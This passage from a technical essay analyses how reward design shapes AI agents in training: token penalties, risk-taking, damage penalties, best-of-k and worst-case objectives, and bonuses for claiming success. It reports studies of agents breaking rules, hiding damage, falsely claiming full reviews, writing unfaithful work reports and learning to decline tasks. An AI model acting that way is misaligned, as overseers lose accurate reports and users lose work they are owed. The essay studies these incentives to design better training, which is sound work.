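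In training, by contrast, the agent can learn to use more or fewer tokens within the limit, so the reward affects the amount too. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, tokens are free, and the agent has an incentive to do more work whenever that makes success even slightly more likely. To counter this, a designer can subtract a price for every token. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the rule for the best length $L$ under a fixed price $\lambda$: the agent should stop where the accuracy gained from one more token equals the price,

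$$\frac{d}{dL}\,\text{Acc}(L) = \lambda$$

Accuracy is normally still rising at that point.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for success and loses 0.1 for every thousand tokens it uses, and its chance of success after $n$ thousand tokens is $1 - 0.5^n$. The first thousand tokens add 0.5 to the chance, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. The fourth adds less than the 0.1 deduction, so the agent does best to stop after three thousand, with an 87.5% chance of success and an average reward of 0.575. On a harder job, the chance is $1 - 0.95^n$. The first thousand tokens add only 0.05, and each later thousand adds less, so the agent does best not to start, even though 45 thousand tokens would give it a 90% chance of success.

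Giving up can be the right choice. If a thousand tokens really cost a tenth of what a finished job is worth, the designer should want the agent to leave the hard job alone. But the agent may give up on jobs worth finishing if the penalty per token is higher than the real cost, for example because the designer chose it to shorten the answers to easy questions.

A token penalty more easily discourages careful work that the tests don't score. Suppose an agent makes a backup that takes 200 tokens and never affects the tests. Under a pass/fail reward, the incentive to make the backup is exactly zero, so the habit may survive training. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the incentive is −0.02, and any penalty above zero would make it negative. The agent may also save tokens by skipping work and reporting it as done, depending on how the designer rewards the report.

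A token penalty can also change which method the agent chooses. In the billing example, the best policy under a pass/fail reward is to use the risky script and then run the full suite, which passes 90% of the time. If the suite takes 2,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.1 per thousand lowers that policy's score from 0.90 to 0.70, not counting the tokens both methods use. The hand edit without the suite now scores highest, because it passes 80% of the time. Here the penalty reduces both testing and risk-taking, the reverse of what the bonus for testing did.

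When all the attempts in a group have the same result, GRPO favours the shortest one just as strongly under a tiny token penalty as under a large one. Suppose that three attempts at a job all fail, after 10, 11 and 12 thousand tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, their rewards are −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2, and their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A penalty a thousand times smaller gives exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out the size of the penalty. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company that makes the Cursor code editor, describes this problem and gives it as the reason for dropping the division.

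### Charging less for hard jobs

A single penalty per token can thus be too small to shorten easy jobs and too large for hard ones. Researchers have tried many solutions, some of which penalize length only when an attempt succeeds. One method multiplies the reward for success by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every token, while a failure scores zero at any length. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, also penalizes only successes. A successful attempt earns 1 if it stays within an allowance of $N$ tokens, and $1 - \alpha\ln(n/N)$ if it uses a larger number $n$.

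In Cursor's method, the price falls as the work goes on. The penalty for an amount of work $x$, which combines tokens, tool calls and turns, is

$$\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

so one more unit costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$. The constants $k$ and $q$ set how fast that price drops. The reasoning is that a user notices each extra step on a quick request much more than on a job that takes hundreds of tool calls.

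A third approach penalizes work more heavily on tasks the agent already solves often. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty to a constant times the proportion of successful attempts in the group, with a small minimum for tasks the agent never solves.

The table compares these rules on the two jobs above. The falling price starts at 0.1 per thousand tokens, with $k = 4$ per thousand tokens and $q = 0.5$. The last row shows where the agent settles if each update takes the solve rate as given.

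| Pricing rule | Easy job: tokens used, success | Hard job: tokens used, success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per thousand tokens | 3,000, 88% | none, 0% |
| 0.01 per thousand tokens | 6,000, 98% | 32,000, 81% |
| Discount factor of 0.9999 per token | 3,000, 88% | 8,000, 34% |
| Falling price, starting at 0.1 | 5,000, 97% | 35,000, 83% |
| 0.1 per thousand, times the solve rate | 3,000, 88% | 8,000, 34% |

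Not penalizing tokens in failed attempts gets the agent to start on the hard job, but also removes any reason to give up quickly on a hopeless one. Under the solve-rate rule, the penalty per token rises as the agent gets better at the hard job, which discourages the long work that made it better. The rule sets the same penalty per token for a problem the agent always solves by working for a long time as for one it always solves at once.

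The price doesn't have to depend on difficulty for the agent to work more on hard jobs. With a uniform price at the true cost of tokens, the agent uses 32 thousand tokens on the hard job against 6 thousand on the easy one, as the second row shows. Lowering the price for hard jobs makes sense if their solutions are worth more, or if the agent needs long attempts early in training to learn. *Not All Tokens Matter* takes the second view and recommends rewarding length at first, then penalizing it only once accuracy has stopped improving.

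### What happened when researchers charged for length

The theory in Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, explains when a price should cost no accuracy. Let a policy succeed with probability $p$ and take $L$ steps on average when it does. With a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, its discounted reward is approximately

$$p\,\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr)$$

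If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy always has the highest success rate, and length only breaks ties. The proof assumes a finite set of policies, and the required value of $\gamma$ depends on the problem. With a lower $\gamma$, a shorter policy that succeeds less often can earn a higher return.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models on mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without discounting. Accuracy barely changed on the school-level set GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 91.07% with discounting and 91.06% without, while its answers shrank by 22%, from 218 tokens to 170. With discounting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score rose from 80.87% to 81.07%, and its answers were 13% shorter. On a harder set of olympiad problems, discounting cut the tokens Microsoft's Phi-4 used by a third and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

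The accuracies match closely partly because of how the researchers selected the runs. For each model and dataset, they tried several discount factors and kept the shortest run whose accuracy in training was at least as good as without discounting. The results show that such a discount factor exists and that the accuracy carries over to new problems, but not that one chosen in advance would preserve accuracy. In a further experiment with a smaller model, stronger discounting reduced accuracy.

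Ayoub and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on which tokens are discounted. They discounted only the reasoning, which they wanted to shorten. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about half a point to a point, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the grader needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Other researchers disagree about why shortening answers sometimes lowers accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses sharply once answers become shorter than the model needs. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss to poor training technique. Its penalty simply cuts off answers that exceed a length limit. With better reward normalisation and better-chosen training problems, among other changes, it shortened outputs by over 70% and was still more accurate than earlier methods. Both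 explanations can be right, since better technique may let a model use fewer tokens before its accuracy collapses.

Xiang and colleagues tested their length penalty, which depends on the solve rate, on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, average length on the MATH-500 problems dropped from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. However, the limit favors the trained model in this comparison, because the original model's average on AIME was so close to the limit that many of its answers must have been cut off.

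It is less clear that the solve rate was responsible. The penalty was at most 0.0001 per thousand tokens, far too little to matter next to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If the training divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the pressure to shorten answers came mainly from groups where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. In those groups, the division cancels the size of the penalty, including the solve rate. Easy problems would still get shorter answers because the agent solves them every time. In the same comparison, the trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%. A model trained elsewhere with a fixed penalty on correct answers had a ratio of 4.57, so most of the adaptation seems possible without a penalty that depends on difficulty.

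The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also includes a method in which the user states a token budget in the prompt and the designer rewards the model for keeping to it. Among the models that Xiang and colleagues compared, one trained to hit an exact budget had a ratio of 1.01, meaning it used about as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones, as instructed.

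All these experiments used mathematics problems, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, worked with agents that repair real software. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 640 tasks, once with plain GRPO and once with their own method, HERO. HERO compares each attempt's length with the lengths of other attempts that had the same result, so failures don't count as inefficient merely because they tend to be long. It ignores length until more than 60% of the agent's attempts at a task succeed, then gradually gives length more weight. HERO applies this weight after standardising the lengths, so the standardising can't cancel it. A final step ensures that no failed attempt gets a higher advantage than a successful one.

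The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and the average number of tokens the agent read and wrote per task.

| Model size | Before training | Plain GRPO | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 32.8%, 4.5 million | 37.4%, 6.8 million | 40.0%, 4.5 million |
| 9 billion | 45.0%, 4.5 million | 47.0%, 5.9 million | 49.2%, 3.5 million |
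| 35 billion | 57.2%, 2.9 million | 59.2%, 5.2 million | 60.6%, 2.7 million |

Plain GRPO increased token use in every case, as one would expect when the reward doesn't penalise tokens and more work helps. In the *TRIAGE* experiments, where many steps were redundant, it reduced token use. HERO solved more tasks than GRPO with fewer tokens, and did so again on a second set of 300 problems in nine programming languages. The second set matters because, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory. HERO also penalises individual turns in which the model's choice of tokens was unusually predictable, a sign of repetitive behaviour, so its gains can't all be credited to how it handles difficulty.

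Accuracy and token counts don't show which work the agents stopped doing. Xiang and colleagues counted words associated with different kinds of reasoning before and after training. Answers became 51% shorter on average, but words for checking a result fell by 66%, from 7.1 to 2.4 per answer, and words for changing course fell by 62%. Repetition fell by 53%, about as much as length. The lost checks evidently did little harm to the score on mathematics problems with a known answer. We can't assume the same for a coding agent, because a check may be the only thing that reveals a corrupted file the tests don't cover.

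## How does a reward set how much risk an agent takes?

Under a pass/fail reward, the coding agent loses no reward for corrupting a file that no test covers. A failed repair scores 0 whether the agent left everything as it found it or deleted a customer database. The average reward is the chance of passing, so training favours whichever method passes most often, whether it is reckless or timid.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service jobs that came with rules, such as reading a file before changing it. Breaking a rule did not affect whether a job counted as done. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agents learned to do the jobs but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

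### Floors and long shots

A pass/fail reward also has a floor of zero. Suppose a grader counts the tests an agent has fixed, subtracts the ones it has broken, and records zero if the result is negative. The agent can stop, or it can run a script that has a 30% chance of fixing three more tests and a 70% chance of breaking three. On average, the script lowers the net number of fixed tests by 1.2.

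| Position so far | Reward for stopping | Average reward for running the script |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tests ahead | 3 | 1.8 |
| 2 tests behind | 0 | 0.3 |

An agent that is ahead does best to stop, but one that is behind does best to run the script, because a win would raise its score to 1 and the floor keeps a loss from lowering its score any further. Without the floor, the agent that is behind would score −2 for stopping and −3.2 on average for running the script, so it would stop.

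A pass/fail reward gives every failure the same lowest score. Suppose a repair needs a quality of 50 to pass, and quality follows a bell curve. If the average is 40, a predictable method with a standard deviation of 5 passes 2% of the time, while an erratic one with a standard deviation of 20 passes 31% of the time. If the average is 60, the predictable method passes 98% of the time and the erratic one 69%. An agent with failing tests and few tokens left is in a position like the first case, so it has an incentive to try something drastic.

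### Putting a price on damage

The obvious remedy is to let the score go below zero when the agent does damage. Suppose a careful method succeeds 60% of the time. A fast one succeeds 70% of the time but does damage in 10% of runs. If the designer subtracts a penalty $D$ for damage, the careful method scores higher when

$$0.7 - 0.1D < 0.6$$

which means that $D$ must exceed 1. If the designer sees only half of the damage, the fast method loses $0.05D$ on average, and $D$ must exceed 2.

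A designer who isn't sure how much damage goes unseen might choose a penalty of 4 to be safe, but the same penalty applies to other tasks. Take a harder task that only the fast method can do, with a 15% chance of success and the same 10% chance of damage. The table gives average rewards when the designer sees half of the damage. An agent that declines a task gets 0.

| Penalty | Careful method, ordinary task | Fast method, ordinary task | Fast method, harder task |
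|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

With a penalty of 4, the agent does best by declining the harder task. This is a mistake if the damage is as bad as 1.2 successes are good, because the attempt is then worth 0.03 on average, but it is the right choice if the damage is as bad as two successes are good. The correct penalty is the actual harm divided by the proportion of damage the designer sees, which gives 2.4 in the first case. In practice, the designer can only roughly estimate the harm and the proportion seen, and the agent can change that proportion by hiding damage.

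Training can exaggerate this caution. When every attempt at a hard task fails, only the penalty makes one attempt score differently from another, and the surest way to avoid it is to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents with a penalty and no reward for success, the success rate fell to zero in every run. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a milder case in a model that writes text. Several penalties for faults such as repetition together outweighed the positive rewards, and the model began echoing its prompt. The researchers then cut the penalties by 60–75%.

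Li and Shi's method keeps the reward for success and penalises only specific actions that a program can detect, such as a command that deletes a directory. It also gives a small reward for the permitted alternative and starts training with a few demonstrations of it. They tested a harm penalty on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13, so the agent had not become passive.

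The success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, a difference well within the variation between the five runs. With so few successes, the experiment could easily miss a real drop in performance. It also doesn't show whether a more capable agent would start to decline hard tasks. To find out, researchers need to score helpfulness and safety separately, as *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) does in a study of agents that may quit a task.

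### When a failure could mean ambition or idleness

So far the designer has wanted less risk, but sometimes the riskier approach is better. An attempt to find the root cause of a bug may fail, while a patch that hides the symptom nearly always passes. Economists have studied how to encourage people to choose the more ambitious project when nobody can see how hard they work.

In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2023) model scientists who each choose their project's risk $r$ and their own effort $e$, both between 0 and 1. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but its results are more valuable if it works. Scientists dislike effort and uncertain income, but not risk in itself. The scientific community sees only the value of each result and decides how much to reward it. It sets these rewards to make its own members as well off as possible,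 within a budget that grows with their total output.

If the scientific community could see effort, it would give everyone who worked hard the same reward, and nobody would have a reason to avoid a risky project. Because effort is hidden, equal rewards would encourage idleness, so the community has to reward a publication more than a failure, which discourages risk. A failed project suggests that a scientist was willing to take risks but also that they may not have worked hard, and the community can give only one reward for it. The community could make risky work attractive again by rewarding major discoveries very highly, but that would make incomes more uncertain, so it does this only partially.

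In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a project is publishable with probability $\sqrt{e}(1-r)$, and a published result is worth $r\sqrt{e}$ on average. Expected output is the product:

$$s(r,e) = e\,r\,(1-r)$$

Output reaches its maximum of 0.25 at full effort and $r = 1/2$. Under the rewards scientists would choose for themselves, it is only about 0.174. A planner who put output first could get 0.25 but would leave the scientists worse off. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that risk-taking is always too low covers only a simpler model, in which effort affects whether a result is publishable but not how valuable it is. In the fuller model, they consider too much risk-taking far-fetched but can't rule it out.

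An agent in training has no income to protect. If its reward equals the value of the result, it maximises $e\,r(1-r)$ minus any penalty for effort. The best risk is again 1/2, and effort and risk no longer conflict. But if the agent gets 1 for any publishable result and 0 otherwise, it maximises $\sqrt{e}(1-r)$ and chooses $r = 0$, where every result is publishable but worthless. Scoring only whether the work is acceptable therefore recreates the scientists' problem, even though the agent is not averse to risk.

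Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, ask what payments an employer should choose to encourage both hard work and a risky project. The employee can pick a safe project, which takes no effort and tends to give middling results, or a risky one, where effort improves the odds but very good and very bad results are both more common. The employer sees only the output. The employer looks for the cheapest payments that make the employee accept the job, choose the risky project and work at it as hard as intended. If $v(x)$ is the employee's satisfaction with the payment for output $x$, and $\varphi'$ is the cost of providing slightly more satisfaction, the best payments satisfy

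$$\varphi'(v(x)) = \lambda + \mu\,l(x) - \eta\,l_s(x)$$

Here $l(x)$ measures how strongly the output indicates extra effort, and $l_s(x)$ is how many times more likely the output is under the safe project than under the risky one. The constants $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\eta$ reflect how hard it is to meet each of the three requirements. Payment rises with evidence of effort and falls with evidence that the agent chose the safe project.

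Chade and Swinkels illustrate this with an example that has three possible outputs. The safe project always gives the middle one. The risky project gives each output a third of the time if the employee makes a moderate effort, and usually gives the low one if the employee makes no effort. The table converts their solution into payments.

| What the payments have to encourage | Low output | Middle output | High output | Average cost |
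|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 0.09 | 3.46 | 4.34 | 2.63 |
| Effort and the risky project | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9.57 | 3.42 |

With the payments in the first row, the safe project would bring in 3.46 for certain and require no effort, while the risky project would bring in only 2.63 on average. To make the risky project attractive, the employer cuts the middle payment sharply, pays far more for a high output and pays slightly more for failure. Moderate effort also becomes more expensive to encourage, so the employer is sometimes better off accepting the safe project or demanding even more effort.

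The pattern of higher, lower and higher payments holds under a condition on how informative each output is. In one of the exceptions Chade and Swinkels give, the agent is paid less for very low outputs than if the employer could dictate the project, because the payments that discourage the safe project also weaken the incentive to work, which the employer has to restore.

An agent in training would not need a higher average reward to take a risk, but a high reward for a middling result gives any agent a reason to settle for that result. Suppose a designer gives a coding agent 0.8 for hiding a symptom and 1 for a full repair. If an attempt at the full repair is equally likely to achieve nothing, hide the symptom or succeed, its average reward is 0.6. The agent does better to hide the symptom for a certain 0.8. With these odds, attempting the repair is the better choice only if the partial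 credit is below 0.5.

Pay that falls little with failure and rises steeply with success resembles stock options, and it can lead a cautious person to take more risk. It encourages a risk-neutral agent to take the long shots described earlier. Chade and Swinkels point to a separate literature on contracts for people who would otherwise take too much risk.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

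Some training methods deliberately encourage variety. If a user can run an agent $k$ times and keep an attempt that passes, only one attempt needs to pass. Researchers call the probability of this *pass@k*, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a task the agent solves with probability $p$. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models on the expected best reward in a set of attempts instead of the average, which keeps their outputs more diverse.

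Training an agent on the best of eight attempts can lower its average success rate. Suppose a bug has one of two causes that look the same from outside. One method fixes the first cause, which accounts for 60% of cases, and another fixes the second. An agent that always uses the first method succeeds 60% of the time, and running it eight times doesn't help, because all eight attempts at a bug succeed or fail together. An agent that picks either method with equal probability on each attempt succeeds 50% of the time, but at least one of its eight attempts works 99.6% of the time. Training on the best of eight would favor the second agent, lowering the average success rate by 10 percentage points while raising the chance of at least one success by almost 40.

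*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) considers graded rewards, where the preference for spread is more direct. An approach that always scores 0.6 has an expected best score of 0.6 over eight attempts. One that scores 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 otherwise has an expected best score of 0.94, even though its average score is half as high. The objective also leaves out whatever happens in the discarded attempts. If each attempt acts on a live system and has a 10% chance of doing damage, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts does damage is 57%.

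Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measured the loss in average success. They trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and tested it on 500 new problems. Over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% before training to 85.5% after, while the success rate of a single attempt fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Ordinary training might have raised the single-attempt rate, in which case the loss relative to ordinary training would be larger.

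The loss is puzzling at first, because on any one problem a higher $p$ improves both measures. The explanation lies in how pass@k divides the training between problems. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k = 8$, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 5.6, one it solves half the time gets 0.06, and one it solves 90% of the time gets almost zero. All problems share the same network, so an update that makes a rare success more likely can make the model worse at problems it usually solves. Barakat and colleagues found this conflict in two larger models too, where the updates that would help with the hardest problems tended to work against average success.

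Training sometimes improves both the single-attempt success rate and the best-of-several result. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares three training methods on a small model that started with a single-attempt success rate of 19.2%. All three raised both measures. The paper's own method reached 46.6% on single attempts and 73.9% on the best of 32, compared with 42.6% and 69.4% for GRPO. Each method was run once, and the model had far more room to improve than the one Barakat and colleagues trained. A trade-off between average and best results may matter mainly once a model already solves most of the problems.

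### Rewarding the worst outcomes

Risk-sensitive training aims to shape the whole distribution of rewards and not only its average, as *RiskPO* (2025) explains. One common objective, *conditional value at risk*, is the average of the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$, with $q_\alpha$ the score that separates the worst $\alpha$ of outcomes from the rest,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha\,\right]$$

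*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates this from a batch of attempts, using the score at the cut-off to select the worst ones for the update. Changing the update avoids having to find a suitable Markov reward, which does not exist for most risk-sensitive goals.

In the earlier example of the careful and fast methods, suppose the designer sees all damage but sets the penalty too low, at 0.8, and that every run that does damage also fails.

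| Choice | Average reward | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful method | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fast method | 0.62 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the worst 20% of runs makes the agent avoid the fast method despite the low penalty. But it gives the agent no reason to use the careful method, because the worst 20% of that method's runs are all ordinary failures. If the reward also subtracted even a tiny amount for each token, doing nothing would score best. Training on the worst 50% gives the agent a reason to work, but the fast method scores best again. In this example, no choice of $\alpha$ makes the careful method best, but a penalty slightly above 1 does so with ordinary training. If the reward left out damage, changing $\alpha$ would not make training account for it.

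Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested such objectives on small language models. In one task, a model with 70 million parameters continued film reviews and scored up to 1 for positive sentiment. Training on the worst 10% of outputs gave an average score of 0.66 on the worst 20%, while training on the worst 90% gave 0.29. On the worst 80%, which is closer to an overall average, training on the worst 10% gave the lower score, 0.79 compared with 0.89. The averages varied by about 0.25 between runs, so this difference of 0.10 is uncertain.

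In two other tasks, which were about avoiding toxic or harmful text, training on the worst 10% was better on both measures. However, the scores covered only toxicity and harmfulness, so a model that became less useful would not have scored lower. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so that a user can choose how cautious it is for each job. With $\alpha$ set to the matching level, it scored 0.67 on the worst 20% of the film reviews and 0.90 on the worst 80%, about as well as separate models trained for each level.

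The evidence is weaker for agents that act. Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, trained agents to search websites and fill in forms. Without constraints, their agent completed 72.3% of tasks and had a failure rate of 18.2%. With limits on costs and a conditional-value-at-risk term, completion rose to 80.5% and failures fell to 12.5%. Average success did not fall with the added caution, but the improvement may have little to do with the risk term, because the compared settings also differed in how heavily they penalised failure and how many requests the agents made.

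## Why does rewarding success also reward claiming success?

The hidden tests for the billing bug run only on the code, so the closing message doesn't affect the coding agent's score. Many jobs have no such tests. Suppose the designer also asks the agent to read all the company's invoice templates and look for the same mistake. No test can show whether the agent read them, so the designer has a second language model grade the closing message. This grader adds 0.5 to the reward if the message says the agent reviewed every template. An agent that claims this without opening any templates gets the same 0.5 as one that reviewed them all.

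*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses a small model in which an agent chooses how much effort to put in, which the designer can't see, and then claims success or failure. If the designer verifies the outcome, only a real success earns the bonus. Otherwise, the agent makes whichever claim pays more, so any bonus for success, however small, leads it to claim success even when it has failed.

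The bonus then stops rewarding effort. Take a simple case in which effort $e$, between 0 and 1, is also the chance of success and costs the agent $\tfrac12 e^2$. If the designer pays a bonus $w$ and verifies a proportion $v$ of the outcomes, the agent's average payoff is

$$w\,\bigl[(1-v) + v\,e\bigr] - \tfrac12 e^2$$

which is highest at $e = vw$. With a bonus of 1, the agent makes full effort if the designer verifies everything, a quarter of that if the designer verifies a quarter, and none if the designer verifies nothing. Raising the bonus to 4 restores full effort when the designer verifies a quarter of the outcomes, but a false claim that nobody verifies then earns 4 as well.

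In the template job, the agent's log records which files it opened, so the designer can check it to catch a false claim. Suppose reading the templates takes 3,000 tokens, with a penalty of 0.1 per thousand, and an agent caught making a false claim loses the 0.5 and is sometimes fined as well.

| How the designer checks the log | Reads them and says so | Skips them and says "done" | Skips them and admits it |
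|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| in 25% of episodes, no fine | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0 |
| in 25% of episodes, fine of 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0 |
| in 40% of episodes, fine of 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the third row, the fine is large enough that the agent does best to read the templates. But if it runs out of tokens before it gets to them, the fine is too small to make it report that honestly, and it still does better to claim that it read them than to admit that it didn't.

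The designer could close that gap by giving the agent a small reward for admitting that it skipped the templates. With the penalty in place, any reward between 0.125 and 0.20 works, because admitting then beats lying and reading the templates still beats both. Without the penalty, the reward for admitting would have to exceed 0.375 to beat lying, and the agent would then do better to skip the templates and admit it than to read them.

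### When does it pay to admit damage?

An agent may also have something worse to report than unfinished work. Suppose the script that rewrites dates has corrupted some files. If the agent admits this, the designer subtracts $d$ from the reward. If it says nothing, the designer finds the damage with probability $m$ and then subtracts $d + h$, where $h$ is a surcharge for hiding it. Silence costs the agent $m(d+h)$ on average, so admission pays only if $d \le m(d+h)$, which rearranges to

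$$h \ge \frac{d\,(1-m)}{m}$$

With $d = 2$ and $m = 0.25$, the surcharge has to be at least 6. An agent that hides damage then loses 8 if the designer finds it and nothing otherwise, so it loses 2 on average, the same as if it had admitted the damage. If the designer finds only 10% of hidden damage, the surcharge has to be at least 18, and at 1% it has to be at least 198.

Surcharges of that size are hard to apply. If a job is worth 1 and the reward can't go below zero, the designer can take away at most 1, so with $m = 0.25$ the penalty for admitted damage can't exceed 0.25 without giving the agent a reason to hide it. Large penalties also make the checker's mistakes more harmful. If it wrongly accuses 1% of agents that did no damage, a penalty of 8 lowers the average reward of harmless agents by 0.08 per episode, which may be enough to make them decline jobs. And if the agent learns to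 hide damage better, so that the designer finds 10% of it instead of 25%, a surcharge of 6 is no longer enough to make admission the better choice.

### Charging less for an admission

The designer can also lower the penalty for admitted damage and leave the penalty for hidden damage unchanged. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this remedy for law enforcement in 1994. In their model, offenders who report themselves pay a sum equal to the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet. Offenders then have no reason to hide, and the law still deters offences equally well. The authorities save money because they need not investigate anyone who has come forward.

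Both remedies satisfy the same inequality, but they penalize damage by different amounts. The fast method succeeds 70% of the time and does damage in 10% of runs, while the careful one succeeds 60% of the time. The agent prefers the careful method only if a damaging run lowers its reward by more than 1 on average.

| Penalties | Admitted damage | Hidden damage, if found | What the agent does | Average cost of damage | Fast method (careful: 0.60) |
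|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | 2 | 2 | hides it | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Lower for admission | 0.5 | 2 | admits it | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Higher for hiding | 2 | 8 | admits it | 2 | 0.50 |
| None for admission | 0 | 2 | admits it | 0 | 0.70 |

(In the second and third rows, the agent is exactly indifferent, so the designer would have to make admission slightly cheaper.)

The leniency Kaplow and Shavell describe produces honest reports but leaves deterrence unchanged. If the damage is as bad as two lost successes, a penalty of 0.5 was already too low, and the agent keeps using the fast method. Only the surcharge changes both the report and the choice of method. A full amnesty also produces honest reports, but it removes the penalty for damage.

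The second row may still be worth having, because the designer learns about all of the damage instead of a quarter of it, and can restore the files. Only a tenth of the runs do damage here, so the designer can skip at most a tenth of the checks.

### How often agents overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often commercially available agents overclaim. Its test, OverclaimBench, consists of five jobs much like the template review. In each job, an agent must read between 100 and 519 files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, write a one-page brief, and report how it scoped its review. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Every set fits in the working memory of every model they tested, so lack of room doesn't explain why an agent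 leaves files unread.

They ran each of 12 models 20 times per job. Eight were commercial models run in their makers' own command-line programs, and four had publicly available weights. One model refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the log to list the files each agent had seen, counting a file if the agent was shown even one line found only in that file. A language model then compared the agent's final report with this list.

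| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. That rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but it didn't mention the gap in 54. A penalty for false statements alone would not apply to those 54 reports.

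Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. They missed defects because they hadn't read the evidence, not because they made the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted their gaps missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

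The rates probably don't hold for agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the one-line rule is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and under that rule none of them could count as overclaiming.

In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required the agent to share the work with copies of itself, called subagents, or forbade it to do so. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise is hard to interpret, because the reviews that agents leave incomplete even with subagents may differ from those they leave incomplete without them. Still, the total number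 of misleading reports fell by about a third, because the agents completed more reviews, not because they became more candid about incomplete ones.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from software developers' recorded conversations with coding agents in ordinary use, and checked each claim against the agent's earlier actions. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. They don't offer this as an estimate for all such conversations, because the developers had chosen to share their logs and some claims couldn't be checked.

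This category is broader than overclaiming about files and includes honest mistakes. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". It had done real work and may have been confused about where to push it. If all the errors were honest mistakes, we might expect them to understate the work about as often as they overstated it. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents took back after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. That looks like a bias towards success, but users are also more likely to notice and challenge a fix that doesn't work than an agent that understates its work.

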